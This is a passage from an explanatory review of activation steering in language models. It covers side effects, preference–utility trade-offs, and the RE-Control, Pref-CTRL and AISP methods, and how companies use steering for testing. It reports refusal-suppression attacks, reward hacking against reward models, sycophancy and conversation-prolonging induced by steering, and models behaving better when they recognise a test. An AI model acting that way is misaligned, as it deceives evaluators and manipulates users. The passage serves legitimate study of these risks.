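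This check is easy to run, but it may not be enough. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) finds that the harmful part of a vector isn't confined to any single known direction, though it seems separable from the part that steers. How the vector is made also matters. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), vectors taken from models after narrow, unsafe fine-tuning made other behaviour worse too, often more than the fine-tuning itself had. Vectors from safe fine-tuning had no comparable effect.

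In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of side effects. They used five activation methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or, as a test of robustness, suppress refusals. They then measured what else changed across 18 datasets.

Social behaviours, such as flattery and trying to prolong the conversation, worsened most, by up to 76%. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so a developer who relied on them would miss most of the damage. Some effects were hard to foresee. For example, steering against hallucination made Gemma 2 2B agree more with left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B agree more with right-leaning ones.

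The average damage partly reflects the attempts to suppress refusals, which are attacks rather than ordinary uses of steering. Rejecting any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless prompts reduced side effects, which often more than doubled without this filter. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which applies the vector only to prompts whose activations resemble those of the intended prompts, gave a better balance for refusal and hallucination. It worked less well for bias, because the prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones.

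### Why stronger steering makes text less useful

An ordinary grade for a steered answer combines preference, meaning how far the model favours the target, with utility, meaning its ability to write a usable answer. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A restaurant review, for example, can be usable whether it is positive or negative.

They measure both with a matched pair of answers, one that shows the target and one that shows its opposite. Suppose the unsteered model gives each answer a probability of 3%, and steering changes these to 3.8% and 0.2%. Preference is the target answer's share of the two probabilities combined, so it rises from 50% to 95%. Utility is the combined probability, which falls from 6% to 4%. Utility is a rough measure because it counts every other good answer the model might write as a failure.

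Their explanation for the trade-off is that activations normally stay within a limited region, and the later layers have learned to handle only that region. A steering vector moves the activation towards the target, but if it goes far enough it also leaves the region. As formulas:

*log-odds of preference = (a × strength + b) × validity + c*

*log-odds of utility = d × validity + e*

Validity is near 1 inside the region and falls towards 0 outside it. This example uses invented values of 1 for *a*, 4 for *d* and 0 for the other constants, and defines validity as 1 / (1 + strength²/16).

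| Strength | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 72% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 83% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 88% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 83% | 69% |

The first two units of strength raise preference by 33 points and lower utility by 2 points. Increasing the strength from 4 to 8 makes both worse. The formula would also explain why the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues found stops holding at large strengths, since their account has no validity term.

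Xu and colleagues found similar curves for vectors, LoRA and direct changes to the weights in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In most cases the formulas explained more than 95% of the variation. This fit is weaker support for the formulas than it sounds, because the preference formula has up to nine adjustable parameters when positive and negative strengths get separate validity curves. Many other formulas would fit a smooth curve equally well.

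The account also assumes that a vector affects utility almost entirely by pushing activations out of the normal region. But the safety results show that a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction can change refusals while activations are still within that region. The gains that disappeared when Yang and colleagues reversed their vectors also suggest a direct effect. There are probably two kinds of side effect, then: general damage from pushing too far, and specific changes from pushing in a direction that other behaviours share. Lowering the strength should greatly reduce the first, but avoiding the second may require a different vector.

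Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method called SPLIT. It keeps both answers in each pair probable, which protects utility, and adds a penalty if the target answer isn't sufficiently more probable than its opposite. On a small set of AxBench concepts, SPLIT vectors in Gemma 2 9B reached an overall score of 1.65, compared with 1.56 for RePS and 1.06 for difference of means. When they trained LoRA or the weights instead, RePS scored very slightly higher on that model. Better training can therefore reduce the trade-off, but SPLIT improves only modestly on the best earlier method.

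### The missing comparison with guided decoding

AxBench, SteerEval and SteerScope all leave out value-guided decoding. A likely reason is that testing it would require a separate scorer for each of hundreds of concepts. The evidence on this method comes from research on making answers more helpful and less harmful in general, where one reward model is enough.

In 2024, Kong, Wang and colleagues, in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced RE-Control, the method that *Pref-CTRL* builds on. It combines a value function with activation editing:

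1. Have the model write several answers to each prompt, score the finished answers with a reward model, and save the hidden state at every token.
2. Train a network of two or three layers to estimate the final score from a hidden state. At the last token the correct output is the real score. At earlier tokens it is the network's own estimate for the next token, so information about the score gradually spreads backwards.
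3. While the model writes a new answer, calculate which small change to the last layer's hidden state would raise the estimate fastest. Take a few steps in that direction, then choose the next token.

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2), and the estimate rises by 0.4 per unit of the first number and falls by 0.2 per unit of the second. With a step size of 0.5, the new state is (1.2, 1.9). The best direction may be quite different at the next token, whereas an ordinary steering vector would push in the same direction again. Taking only a few small steps keeps the text from drifting too far from what the model would normally write.

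Kong and colleagues compared this method with a fixed steering vector, a prompt and value-guided decoding. They used two datasets, HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, which contains Reddit questions. The table shows the percentage of wins against reference answers, and the total running time for the first column.

| Method | Vicuna 7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon 7B, HH-RLHF | Vicuna 7B, SHP | Llama 3 8B, SHP | Hours, first column |
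|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.6 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 56.3 | 0.60 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3 | 52.6 | 49.3 | 57.0 | 0.65 |
| Prompt | 66.0 | 52.3 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 0.69 |
| Guided decoding | 74.6 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 64.0 | 32.13 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 | 0.85 |
| RE-Control with the prompt | 80.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 77.0 | 0.93 |

RE-Control had the best win rate of any single method in all four tests, and adding the prompt to it always helped. It beat guided decoding by only one percentage point in the first test. Its lead was very large in the third test, mostly because one version of guided decoding did badly; another version scored 55.6%.

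On Falcon, guided decoding got a much higher average reward than RE-Control (4.40 against 3.51) but won fewer comparisons. This looks like the reward hacking described earlier, though a single result can't prove it.

The two methods differed more in speed. Guided decoding took 25 to 67 times as long as RE-Control, because it has to score many candidate tokens at each step, while RE-Control only runs a tiny network on a state the model has already computed. Newer forms of guided decoding narrow this gap by steering fewer tokens or using smaller scorers. A fairer comparison would include these newer forms and use current models.

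*Pref-CTRL* changes how the value function learns. RE-Control's network learns from answers scored separately, but the datasets consist of pairs in which people preferred one answer. Pref-CTRL therefore adds a term that trains the network to rank the preferred answer higher. A second term keeps the network's estimates for the model's own answers close to those for the preferred ones. The first term sometimes lowered the win rate when used without the second.

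The gains over RE-Control depend on the judge. For Vicuna 7B on SHP, the win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.5% according to a Llama model, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% according to GPT-5.1. The same paper also compares several kinds of steering on Hermes 3 8B with the HH-RLHF data:

| Method | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 85.3 | 78.9 | 72.1 |
| Conditional steering vector (CAST) | 86.0 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
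| RE-Control | 85.5 | 84.0 | 73.1 |
| *Pref-CTRL* | 85.7 | 84.3 | 73.6 |
| DPO, which changes the weights | 86.8 | 78.7 | 75.8 |

Two of the three judges put the conditional vector slightly ahead of *Pref-CTRL*, and the third put it well behind. The methods probably performed about equally well, and the choice of judge probably affected the results more than the choice of method. The tests measured only preference, reward, variety and closeness to the prompt, so they don't reveal whether editing towards a high score harms the model's knowledge or mathematical ability, which is the kind of damage SteerScope was built to find.

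Another successor, AISP, needs no value function. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) present it in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, and note that training a value function can take a lot of data, since RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from SHP. AISP adds random noise to the hidden state just before the output layer at every token, writes a batch of complete answers this way, and scores them. It then averages the noise, giving more weight to the noise behind high-scoring answers, and starts the next batch from this average. If the first batch had just two answers, scoring 1 and 2, their weights at a typical setting would be 0.27 and 0.73. After several rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring answer from any batch.

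Kanai and colleagues report that AISP earned higher rewards than RE-Control, and higher rewards than best-of-N for the same number of answers. AISP searches more actively than best-of-N, which draws all its answers from the unsteered model. But this also makes AISP more likely to find answers that the reward model overrates, so its high rewards need checking against human judgement. AISP also lacks RE-Control's main advantage, which is that the model writes only one answer.

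### What adjustable strength offers

If a well-written prompt gives the best balance, the main remaining reason to steer activations is to control how strong the effect is. Prompts offer little of this control, as the tests of emotions showed. With a vector, a developer can raise the strength by 10%, set it separately for each user, or change it halfway through a text. Ostermann and colleagues count the ability to try different strengths without retraining as part of a method's reversibility. But prompts are just as easy to remove, so the difference is how finely a vector's strength can be adjusted.

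Other methods share this advantage with activation steering. Xu and colleagues also multiplied LoRA add-ons and weight changes by an adjustable number and got the same kind of curve. SteerScope tested LoRA at only one strength, so it may underestimate what LoRA can do.

The effect of a given strength also varies between vectors and prompts, so the number doesn't work like a calibrated dial. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a value function that estimates how intense an attribute will be in the finished answer. The software then aims for the level the user requested instead of the maximum. If the user wants formality of 3 out of 5 and the estimate is 4, the edit makes the text less formal. This is probably closer to what people expect from a dial, provided the estimate is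 accurate.

### What AI companies document

Companies have documented steering mostly in demonstrations and tests. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. As intended, it brought the bridge into almost everything. An Anthropic study of social bias from the same year found that turning one feature up or down could also affect biases the researchers weren't targeting. Yang and colleagues cite the study as evidence of entangled concepts.

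Testing may be the more important use of steering. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour weaker evidence. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Prompting is poorly suited to this, because telling a model that a situation is real may make it more suspicious. Side effects matter less in testing than in a product, since nobody needs the steered text, but they can still mislead testers. A vector that damages the model in other ways could cause bad behaviour unrelated to test awareness, so testers need to compare it with random vectors of the same strength.

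None of this establishes that any company routinely steers the models it sells. Activation capping, for instance, has published results only for open models. But a provider could add a vector to a model without changing its weights, and customers would have no direct way to see it. For this reason, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* recommends running safety tests on the model with the steering that users will get, not on the weights alone.
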